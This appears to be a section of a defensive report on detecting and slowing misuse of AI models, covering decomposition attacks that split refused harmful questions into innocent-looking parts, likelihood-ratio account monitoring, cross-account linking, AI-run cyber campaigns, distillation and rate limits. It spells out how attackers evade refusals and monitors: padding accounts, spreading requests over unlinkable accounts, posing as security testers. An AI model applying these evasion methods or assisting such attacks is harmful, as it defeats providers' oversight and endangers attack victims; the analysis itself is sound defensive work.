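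### What splitting a task gains the attacker

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much decomposition helps an attacker and how well a defender can detect it. Their attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task, the strong one answers the parts and the weak one combines the answers. They define misuse uplift as

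uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model − share the weak model completes alone.

This compares the attacker with someone who already has a weaker model, not with someone who has no AI at all.

Existing test questions were unsuitable because weak models could answer many of them and strong models seldom refused the harder ones. The researchers therefore had a model write new multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused it and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1 per cent met these criteria, leaving 50 questions. Each attack could call the strong model 12 times per question.

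| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Best jailbreak | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |

Splitting questions into parts made the most difference with GPT-5, which refused nearly every question when asked directly but answered about 48 per cent of the parts. The weak model alone did no better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the uplift was roughly 25 percentage points. The uplift depends heavily on what the attacker already has. Qwen3-235B, a freely downloadable model, scored 73 per cent by itself, and adding GPT-5 did not raise its score.

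The researchers measured detectability by testing whether a classifier could distinguish the parts of a refused question from those of a similar question that models answer freely. They reported the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard guard model that judged one prompt at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on questions split into parts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

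Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of individual prompts. Their defence keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and has a model read them together. Keeping the latest 30 instead would let an attacker push out the revealing prompts with harmless questions. With a larger model as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. But when the researchers set the defence to catch 90 per cent of harmful users, only 13 to 19 per cent of the users it flagged were harmful, too few for automatic bans.

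### How weak evidence adds up

The sequential likelihood-ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories, is a standard statistical method for combining many weak signals. After each request, the provider recalculates how many times more likely the account's record would be for an attacker than for an ordinary user, and raises an alarm when that ratio is high enough.

Suppose a classifier flags 1 per cent of ordinary users' requests and 10 per cent of an attacker's. The flag is far too weak to justify a block, since nine in ten of the attacker's requests don't trigger it. Each flagged request multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each unflagged one multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. After n requests with F flags, the ratio is

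Λ = 10^F × 0.91^(n − F).

For an ordinary user, the average value of Λ stays at 1 however many requests they send, so the chance that Λ ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most one in a million per ordinary user, the provider flags a user only when Λ reaches 1,000,000. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same 1/α threshold for monitoring a model's output step by step.

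Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The threshold becomes ln 1,000,000 = 13.8, and each of the attacker's requests adds on average

0.10 × ln 10 + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144.

The alarm therefore goes off after about 13.8/0.144 = 96 requests on average. The true average is a few requests higher because the last flag usually pushes the ratio past the threshold. After 100 requests, an attacker with ten flags has a ratio of about 1.9 million, while an ordinary user with one flag has a ratio of about 0.0008.

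That low ratio helps anyone who steals an API key. A thief who takes over an account after 100 ordinary requests gets, on average, about 49 extra requests before the alarm. The provider can reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls lower, but then the one-in-a-million limit on false alarms no longer covers the account's whole life. Instead, false alarms come on average no more than once every million ordinary requests.

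*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that the limit on false alarms holds if the chance of a flag, given everything that came before, never exceeds the assumed rate, even when requests are not independent. Many honest specialists would break that condition. A virologist or security tester might trigger the flag on 10 per cent of requests, and the test would then classify them as attackers as surely as it does real ones. Among ten million ordinary users, the provider expects at most ten false alarms. If one user in a thousand is such a specialist, it could eventually get 10,000 more.

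### Ninety-six requests may be too many

If an attacker needs 100 useful answers and the model answers every request, an alarm at the average of 96 answers would come only four answers before the attacker finishes. At ten answers an hour, the provider would have 24 minutes for enforcement. The timing of the alarm varies widely around that average, so the table gives the chance that it comes by the time the attacker has k answers.

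| Useful answers needed (k) | Chance of an alarm by then |
|---|---|
| 24 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 850 | nearly 100% |

Aggregation of this kind is almost useless at the low estimate of k but catches nearly everyone at the high estimate. Refusals make detection more likely because the test counts every request sent, including those that get no useful answer. The attacker in the invented case gets one useful answer for every three requests, so would have only about 32 after 96 requests. Decomposition reduces this advantage because the model refuses fewer of the parts.

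A provider could raise the false-alarm limit to one in a thousand. This would halve the average to 48 requests but allow up to 10,000 false alarms among ten million ordinary users, which may be tolerable if an alarm leads only to stricter checks. A better classifier helps more. The next table keeps the one-in-a-million limit and the 1 per cent flag rate for ordinary users.

| Share of the attacker's requests flagged | Average requests before an alarm |
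|---|---|
| 2% | about 3,500 |
| 5% | 335 |
| 10% | 96 |
| 20% | 32 |
| 50% | 9 |

Doubling the share of an attacker's requests that are flagged, from 10 to 20 per cent, reduces the number of requests needed for detection by more than tolerating a thousand times as many false alarms does. The attacker can lower the flag rate by splitting the task into more parts, though this requires more answers. Brown and colleagues found that prompts looked more harmless as the number of parts grew.

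Padding the account with ordinary questions has a similar effect. In the worked example, if more than about two-thirds of an attacker's requests are padding, Λ falls on average and the alarm will probably never go off. A provider can guard against this by calculating the ratio for several possible flag rates and averaging the results, much as *Limits of Statistical Assurance* does. With five equally weighted rates, an attacker who triggers the flag 10 per cent of the time would get at most about 11 extra requests on average before the alarm. One who triggers it 2 per cent of the time could still make thousands of requests before standing out.

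### Reading the parts together

A monitor that reads several requests together may detect their combined purpose long before a count of flags would. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on simulated agent conversations in which a user split a harmful task into between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven. In the worked example, an attacker who made seven requests would be caught only if the first six, or all seven, triggered the flag. When up to 10 per cent of harmless conversations could be wrongly flagged, a model that read the whole conversation caught 96 per cent of the harmful ones, while a model that read only the latest message caught 78 per cent.

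With that many false alarms, nearly all the flagged conversations would be harmless if only one in a thousand were harmful. The monitors also had trouble identifying when a conversation became harmful. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor as successful only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The best monitor did this in half of the cases, and most of the misses were too early. Early flags do stop the harm, but some were based on preparatory steps that harmed nobody, and in one of the 21 cases the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had yet appeared.

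Giving a monitor more text does not always improve detection. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a judge that read each session separately with one that read all the sessions together. Both judges' detection rates fell by about half when the attack was visible only across the combined sessions. A third judge, which retained only the 50 most telling fragments, maintained its detection rate. The test used 54 scenarios per condition and one family of models, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it supports keeping the most suspicious prompts rather than the most recent ones.

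### Ten accounts with ten requests each

Account-level tests start over whenever the attacker opens a new account. If the attacker in the worked example spreads 100 requests evenly over ten accounts, none is likely to collect enough flags to be detected. The provider can still combine the evidence across accounts, but only if it knows which ones belong to the same attacker.

| How the provider links the ten accounts | Chance of an alarm within 100 requests |
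|---|---|
| All ten together | 57% |
| Two separate groups of five | 23% |
| No links | about 0.01% |

Linking accounts fully restores the evidence only if every link is correct. If the provider mistakenly adds an unrelated user's account to the group, each of that user's requests cancels about half of the evidence from one of the attacker's requests. The unrelated user may also lose access when the provider bans the group.

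Even when accounts don't share a payment card, a device or a pattern of working hours, their requests may resemble one another. Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from all users. Once a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst ones together. The researchers tested the monitor on hacking tasks that an attacking program had spread over many accounts. A standard monitor caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught attacks split up within one conversation.

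| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

"Caught" here means only that the monitor refused at least one harmful request, so the attacker may already have received many answers. At another setting, with 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the monitor reduced the number of harmful steps before detection from 37 to 25, but it also refused 4.3 per cent of harmless conversations. Detection worsened as harmless traffic grew, and a real service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

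The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Six people attacked it for two months, and they tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak under different user names. A provider can therefore link a person's accounts when that person keeps using similar jailbreaks.

A careful attacker may leave nothing in their account data to link their requests. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups requests by meaning alone. It detected more than 76 per cent of harmful aims while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. Four months later, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the system when many honest users were asking for the same pieces of work as the attacker. TwinGate stopped no attacks when it was allowed to block at most 1 per cent of those users' requests and 0.5 per cent of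 unrelated ones.

None of the other nine defences and reference policies gave reliable protection within the limits either, including one with exact information about what each request could contribute to a harmful task. This is because three strangers asking three innocent questions can produce the same record as one attacker with three accounts. Reading the questions more carefully can't separate these cases, because they differ in who receives the answers. A hypothetical defence with information about who would combine the answers could stop every attack without blocking anybody else. The experiment used constructed programming tasks and traffic, so it does not show how often real misusers manage to keep their accounts from being linked. It does show that if they succeed, a provider needs either a reliable way to link identities or a way to make new ones harder to create.

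Even with a perfect method for linking requests, a company can link only those sent to its own service. If an attacker sends half of the requests to a competitor, each provider sees only half the evidence.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

The worked example used one weak flag, but a provider can also look for activities that dangerous users have in common. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact.

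| Account-level signal | Relation to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Moving between machines inside a network | Average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |
| Stealing stored login details or planting hidden access on a web server | 3 to 5 times as common among the highest-risk users |
| Technical skill | Weak (correlation of 0.28) |
| Number of different techniques | Weak (correlation of 0.27) |
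| Use of chat, API or coding tool | No significant difference |
| Hiding malicious activity from defenders | About equally common at high and low risk |

A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in scores. Most of the banned users, skilled or not, had Claude help them prepare tools, and 67 per cent worked on malware. The highest-risk users also had it work inside networks they had already entered. The espionage campaign used 30 techniques and got the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk users used more than 30. The campaign differed in using a program to chain the steps together, which can't be detected by counting techniques.

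These results are more useful for ranking suspects than for finding them. Guru and colleagues studied only banned accounts, so they can't say how often honest security testers do the same things. The link between network movement and risk probably results partly from the scoring, which gives such activities a high weight.

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires the missing figure, the rate among ordinary accounts. In the sample, 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used Claude to move between machines. If one ordinary account in 10,000 did so, observing this behaviour once would multiply Λ by 650, about as much evidence as 45 requests in the worked example. But it would provide almost no evidence about the other 93.5 per cent of attackers, and it comes late, because an intruder who asks for help reaching a second machine has already broken into the first.

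### Storage and privacy

Storing the evidence need not take much space. A running ratio is one number per account, so the ratios for 100 million accounts would fit in less than a gigabyte. Keeping 30 prompts for each of those accounts, at about 4 kilobytes a prompt, would take about 12 terabytes.

The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a form of surveillance and found that it can burden people who received no harmful help. For most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Linking accounts also requires the provider to compare details such as payments and devices across all its customers, nearly all of them innocent, and a wrong link can expose a stranger's conversations to a reviewer. A provider can keep the ratio and delete the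 text, which would allow some aggregation even under zero data retention, but then no reviewer could check whether an alarm was justified.

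## How do automated attackers shorten the time left to respond?

Automated attackers leave less time to gather evidence that builds up over a whole account, for three separate reasons. Software sends requests faster than a person can type them, which raises q. Several agents can work at once, on different parts of an attack or on different victims. And an agent starts the next step as soon as the last one ends, whereas a person needs time to read the result, decide what to do next and sleep.

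An automated attacker can shorten an attack more by waiting less between steps than by doing each step faster. If breaking into a company takes ten one-hour steps, and a person waits an average of five hours between steps, the attack consists of 10 hours of work and 45 hours of waiting.

| How the attacker works | Time per victim | Victims finished in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 55 hours | 0 |
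| Ten times faster, same waits | 46 hours | 0 |
| At a person's speed, no waits | 10 hours | 2 |
| Ten times faster, no waits | 1 hour | 24 |
| The same, with ten agents on separate victims | 1 hour | 240 |

A ban after 24 hours stops the first two attackers before they finish attacking anyone, but it comes too late for the first victims of the other three. The extra agents in the last row multiply the harm done in the same exposure window, without making any single break-in faster.

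Spreading work across many accounts can also hide a high rate. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Alibaba's copying of Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is about 35 a second in total, but an average of at most about 36 an hour per account, close to the 30 an hour that the script in the invented case sends. A provider that looked at one account at a time might not have found the pace unusual.

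### Thousands of requests and a few decisions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign whose operators had split their work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and, Anthropic estimates, stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign.

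Anthropic gives times for two phases of the work. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep. If the operator answered promptly, the two phases together would take about three to ten and a half hours.

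At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published the figure as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day. The error was large enough to invalidate any calculation that used it as q. At two requests per second, an attacker would pass 850, the high estimate of k, in about seven minutes. That is not a realistic U for an intrusion, because the estimate of k came from novices chatting with a model, and an agent uses many requests for small steps.

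Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, so enforcement time differed between accounts and could have been up to ten days. An account that lasted until the end would have had time for 60 four-hour phases in a row, and more in parallel. The investigation also let Anthropic warn affected organisations and pass intelligence to the authorities, which it could not have done just by banning the first account immediately.

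Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so how long it took to detect is unknown. The operators got past Claude's training by posing as security testers. Anthropic says their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

### A few hours per victim

The intrusions that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 show how little time a defender may have to save one victim. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters started with one stolen developer token and completed a cloud takeover in roughly three hours. A crew that left nearly all the work to AI agents collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating an approach that had already worked once.

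Google has reported other fast attacks. In one, according to ITPro, an attacker took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that captured thousands of login details. *Google Warns of Faster AI Cyberattacks* (Kinchlow, 2026) describes research cited by Google in which an AI-assisted campaign compromised eleven organisations in 26 seconds.

The next table puts these times into the earlier race formula, e^(−U/W̄), with mean exposure windows of 24 hours (as in the invented case) and one hour.

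| Operation | Time taken | Chance of finishing, 24-hour mean window | Chance of finishing, 1-hour mean window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven organisations compromised | 26 seconds | nearly 100% | 99% |
| Stolen token to full cloud control | 3 hours | 88% | 5% |
| Login-theft campaign planned, built and run | 6 hours | 78% | 0.2% |
| Over 2,100 token sets collected | 34 hours | 24% | almost 0% |
| About thirty AI companies attacked | 4 days | 2% | almost 0% |

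*Illustrative: the windows are assumptions, not measurements of any provider's response.*

The low percentages in the last two rows understate the harm, because those attackers began doing harm long before they finished. With a mean window of 24 hours and attacks at an even pace, the last group would have attacked about seven companies on average before enforcement.

The formula also assumes that the exposure window opens when the timed operation begins. If an attacker has already used the model for weeks, the provider has had weeks to catch them, and three hours is only the time available to save one victim. The 26 seconds presumably cover only the break-ins, so a provider might have had much longer to spot the preparation. Companies also chose to publicise these cases, and typical attacks are probably slower.

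Ordinary human review is too slow to protect a particular victim. In the invented case, the flagged account waited nine hours for a reviewer. An attacker who needs three hours to take over a company could take over three in that time.

### When the attacker recovers within hours

Automation also shortens the time attackers need to recover after defenders detect them. Once security companies learn to recognise a piece of malware, its makers have to replace it. A Russian-linked espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until the products no longer detected it.

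Suppose defenders take a week to recognise each new version of a group's malware. If a programmer needs another week to replace it, the group has undetected malware half the time. If AI agents replace it in two hours, the group has undetected malware 99 per cent of the time. Halving the detection time would reduce that figure from 50 to 33 per cent against the programmer, but only from 99 to 98 per cent against the agents. Anthropic doesn't publish how long attackers take to rebuild malware, and says only that such attackers can "at least in theory" outpace defenders.

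The agents relied on Claude, so Anthropic could interrupt the rebuilding by cutting off access, unless the group had another model ready. Some attackers do have a backup. The group that attacked the AI companies switched automatically to a victim's API keys when it obtained them, so banning its own account at that point would hardly have delayed it.

### Fast attacks are often noisy

Some defenders see an advantage in this speed because it leaves conspicuous evidence. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts say such tools sacrifice stealth for speed. *ARTEX Intrusions*, by the security company Huntress, describes break-ins that used Artex, an open-source system of AI agents that was built for security testing and has been adopted by several hacking groups. Huntress reports more than 270 commands in an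 hour, or about one every 13 seconds, and argues that defenders can spot and stop these intrusions.

Noise can help a defender detect an intruder sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to stop the intruder after that. If a defender detects an intruder immediately but needs eight hours to act, the intruder can run another 2,160 commands at Huntress's rate. To keep that number below 100, the defender has to act within about 22 minutes.

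Signs of an attack may also be visible to some defenders but not others. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's account of a China-linked group that used Artex against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day. One person directed many agents, which ran mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each victim could look for strange commands on its own network, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have seen none of the requests that went to DeepSeek. The agents also avoided computers with security software that might have detected them. Amazon executives quoted in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time to react* (DiMolfetta, 2026) say that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

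For an AI provider, a high request rate is weak evidence of misuse. In the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the misusers had used Claude Code, a programming tool that honest developers also leave running on long tasks. They warn that the most dangerous users are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". Conspicuous activity therefore helps defenders most against careless attackers, and only if the defenders can respond within minutes.

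A flood of automated activity can also slow defenders down. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work, but somebody still had to find the ones that did. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a weekend when Greg Davison took calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found the response firms he rang for help at capacity. When attacks arrive faster than specialists can handle them, R grows while attackers need less time.

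### What automation cannot hurry

Human decisions limit how much a faster model can speed up an attack. If Claude works for four hours and the operator then takes ten minutes to approve the next step, a model a hundred times faster cuts the total from 250 minutes to about 12. The attack becomes only about 20 times faster because the operator now accounts for most of the time. An operator who is asleep adds hours, and five decisions that each wait until morning would stretch a one-day intrusion over most of a week.

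Attackers can remove that limit by automating the person's work. In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believed was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement. The data the attackers had collected pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. In the cases Anthropic published two months earlier, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious cases Anthropic published, a person directed every step, so a provider that looked only for autonomous attacks would miss some of the worst harm.

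Many fast attempts still fail. The espionage campaign broke into only a handful of its 30 targets, and the criminals who attacked the AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Claude also slowed the spies by reporting login details that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so they had to check its results. The espionage campaign took place in 2025, and better models may make fewer such mistakes.

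Attackers also have plenty of software flaws to exploit. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count does not show how many of these flaws AI found. Money does not limit attackers much either. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) puts the AI costs of some campaigns at up to $1,500.

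Physical work remains slow. If an agent gets the answers for a biological project in six minutes instead of ten hours, the laboratory work still takes months, so the authorities lose less than ten hours of the time they have to intervene. But the provider has almost no chance to ban the account before the agent gets the answers.

### Suspending first and reviewing later

Security companies usually recommend automated defence against automated attacks. Microsoft does so in its 2026 security report, which found that AI had cut parts of an intrusion from "days to minutes" (Coker, 2026, in *Microsoft*). The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn* reports that the technology chief of Trellix, another security company, wants defenders to detect threats within 15 minutes. Both companies sell such defences. Still, an average exposure window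 of 15 minutes would stop nearly every attacker who needs three hours, though 97 per cent of those who need 26 seconds would succeed.

AI triage uses a model to read flagged accounts and decide which ones need action. This removes the wait for a human reviewer, but not the time before an account is flagged. In the invented case, the flag came at hour 5, so even an instant suspension would leave the attacker with about 50 answers. An attacker getting 1,000 answers an hour would have 5,000 by then. Against attackers that fast, the provider has to block individual requests, as Anthropic now does automatically on its most capable models for ransomware development and mass data theft.

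An investigation can still take days when AI speeds up the analysis. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the espionage campaign and still needed ten days to establish its full extent.

A provider can suspend accounts automatically and still have a person check each case before it bans the customer permanently or reports them to the police. An attacker then can't keep using the account while the case waits for review. However, a business suspended by mistake also has to wait, so a nine-hour queue would leave it without the service for nine hours.

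Whether it is worthwhile to suspend an account before reviewing it depends partly on the attacker's speed. Suppose an hour of suspension costs an honest customer €100 and an hour of misuse does €900 of damage. Suspension is then cheaper if the chance of misuse is above 100/(900 + 100), or 10 per cent. This threshold is the same however long the review queue is, because both costs grow with every hour of waiting. If automation makes the attacker ten times as harmful per hour, the threshold falls to 1.1 per cent. Among accounts at that threshold, the provider would suspend about 90 honest customers for each misuser. Automated attackers can therefore make the service worse for honest customers even when the provider stops the attacks in time.

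When a thief uses a stolen key, the requests appear under the owner's name, so enforcement mistakes are more likely to hurt an innocent business. Cutting off the key stops the thief but can also shut down the owner's product, so the owner needs a quick way to get a new key. A thief might even send forbidden requests to get a competitor suspended.

Without human review, one error can also repeat many times before anybody notices. The spies persuaded Claude that they were security testers, and they might deceive a model that reads their logs with the same story. A faulty update to a classifier could suspend thousands of customers within minutes. A provider can limit that damage by having the system stop and call staff when suspensions rise far above normal, but a real wave of automated attacks would set off the same alarm. Providers do not appear to have published how often automatic suspensions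 hit the wrong customer, so outsiders can't easily judge how much human review providers can safely postpone.

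## Can rate limits and request budgets buy time?

A provider that cannot respond faster may still be able to slow the attacker down with a rate limit, which caps how much an account can use the model in a given time. The limit may count requests or tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Under a token limit, one long request can use as much of the allowance as many short ones. Per-minute limits keep customers from overloading the service but hardly restrain misuse, since even five requests a minute add up to 7,200 a day. A daily budget is more likely to keep an attacker below k.

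Providers can also give new or unverified accounts a smaller budget. Attackers who keep replacing banned accounts would then never get the full budget. Patient attackers could avoid this by opening accounts early, as the drone developers happened to do.

### When a budget keeps the attacker below k

Let B be the number of useful answers that each account can get per day, and m the number of accounts the attacker runs at once. If every account uses its full budget, the attacker gets mB answers a day. Over an exposure window of W days, that makes mBW answers, so the limit protects only if

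mBW < k.

The attacker in the invented case needs 100 answers, gets ten an hour and loses access after 24 hours. Suppose the provider limits each account to 50 useful answers in any 24 hours. The attacker reaches that limit at hour 5 and can't get more answers until hour 24. Getting the other 50 would then take until hour 29, so the ban stops the attacker from finishing. But an attacker with a second account can get the other 50 without waiting and finish in ten hours, the same time it would take with no limit.

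The reset time also matters. If the budget resets at midnight, an attacker who starts at 9 p.m. gets 30 answers before the reset and 50 after it, for a total of 80 in eight hours. The formula also fails for windows shorter than a day. For a six-hour window it gives 12.5 answers, but the attacker can use the full daily budget of 50 in the first five hours. A provider that responds within hours therefore needs an hourly limit as well.

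Real limits count requests or tokens, whereas B counts useful answers. If a jailbreak works one time in three, a limit of 150 requests a day allows 50 useful answers. A universal jailbreak would allow nearly 150, so a cautious provider should assume that every permitted request succeeds.

### Thousands of accounts with a few requests each

Limits should work best against illicit distillation, the mass copying of a model's answers to train another model, because it takes many requests. *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, an article from The Decoder, mentions one campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. The calculations below use 100,000 as an illustrative value of k. The true value is uncertain, but Anthropic found that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than were collected by the campaigns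 it disclosed in September 2026.

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed that it had also been the target of a distillation campaign. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The table compares this campaign with four against Anthropic. The last column shows how much of the traffic the same accounts could still have sent if each had been limited to 100 requests a day.

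| Campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day | Still possible at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 | 12% |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 | 35% |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 | all |
| Moonshot | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 | all |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 2 days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | all |

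Some accounts were probably much busier than these averages. The average still matters because a limit below it would have prevented the same accounts from doing the same work, even if they had shared it evenly. Zhipu's average may be too low, since the table includes only the exchanges that passed through one part of its system for copying Claude's reasoning. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days, or about 1,100 per account per day if they all came from the 273 accounts.

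A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have seriously slowed Alibaba and Zhipu until they found more accounts. Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts to return to its peak request rate. That number is within reach of the largest resellers, since Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

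No practical rate limit would have slowed Moonshot. Its accounts averaged about six requests a day, while the novices in the laboratory trial sent 23, so a limit strict enough to affect Moonshot would have cut off ordinary beginners first. To keep Moonshot's 5,380 accounts below 100,000 total requests over ten days, Anthropic would have had to limit each one to fewer than two a day. The requests would also have looked ordinary, because Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model.

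The campaign against OpenAI involved even more accounts. Johnson reports 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down, 27 days after the first activity. A limit that kept that many users below a combined 100,000 requests over those 27 days would allow each user about one request every four days. OpenAI is unsure whether all the activity was connected, so fewer accounts may have been under common control.

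Banning accounts one at a time doesn't reduce m for long. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, new accounts appeared within hours to replace the ones Anthropic banned. W in the condition mBW < k therefore has to be the time until the provider stops the whole operation.

Attackers can also spread their traffic over different routes to the same model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises a warning from three US agencies about campaigns that used AI companies' own services, cloud providers and resellers. The campaigns switched routes automatically after a block. A limit that covers only one of these routes doesn't count the attacker's accounts on the others.

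### Small k and limits on risky topics

An attacker who needs only a few answers can stay within almost any limit that an ordinary user would accept. Each account's daily budget has to stay below the number shown in the table.

| Useful answers needed (k) | One account, 1 day | Ten accounts, 1 day | Ten accounts, 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 850 | 850 | 85 | 12 |
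| 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | about 1,400 |

At the low estimate of k, the provider would have to limit each account to about one useful answer every three days to keep an attacker with ten accounts and a week from succeeding. Faster enforcement allows looser limits. If the provider stopped the same attacker within an hour and spread the budget evenly over the day, each account could have up to 57 useful answers a day.

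One instruction can keep an agent working for hours, so the provider has to count the tokens or requests the agent uses. Even then, the customer who drafted a pox-virus proposal in about an hour might have stayed within a normal daily budget. A limit would have been more likely to stop the reseller, whose shared account was far busier.

A provider can instead limit only requests about risky topics. Most people would never notice a budget of five virology answers a day, and the classifier enforcing it only has to recognise the subject, which is easier than judging the user's intentions. But an attacker could still get 35 answers in a week, which is too many if k = 24.

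*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a stricter rule, which in effect sets the request budget for restricted topics at zero until users prove who they are. Everyday questions would need no verification. For advanced biology, chemical synthesis or hacking, users would need an email address from their organisation and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. Wybitul argues that this would also stop attackers from splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, because each part, such as a question about the surface proteins of viruses, would need permission too. That works only if the classifier recognises that each part belongs to a restricted field. The proposal is conceptual, and Wybitul acknowledges that it could reduce privacy and give people unequal access.

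Rate limits on particular topics would do little against distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. Anthropic found that the trained model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the answers concern those subjects.

### What heavy users lose

A strict limit affects honest developers as well as attackers. An agent working at 320 messages an hour, the most that Reflection AI's tests allowed, would use up a 100-message budget in 19 minutes.

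The limits that providers currently advertise to consumers mostly ration scarce computing power. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI restored a five-hour usage limit on ChatGPT Work and Codex for Plus subscribers on 25 August 2026. Subscribers to Pro, a more expensive plan, were exempt. A limit with this exemption makes sense for managing computing power, but it would be a weak defence against misuse because an attacker could pay for Pro.

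Even modest cuts to usage limits are noticeable. Barlow (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* that paying customers began reaching their limits up to 40 per cent faster in November, after OpenAI corrected a billing mistake. If a task now uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, a subscription covers about 29 per cent less work. OpenAI is also testing a single allowance for chat and longer tasks, which could make heavy users run out sooner. The single allowance should reach more plans in December, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*.

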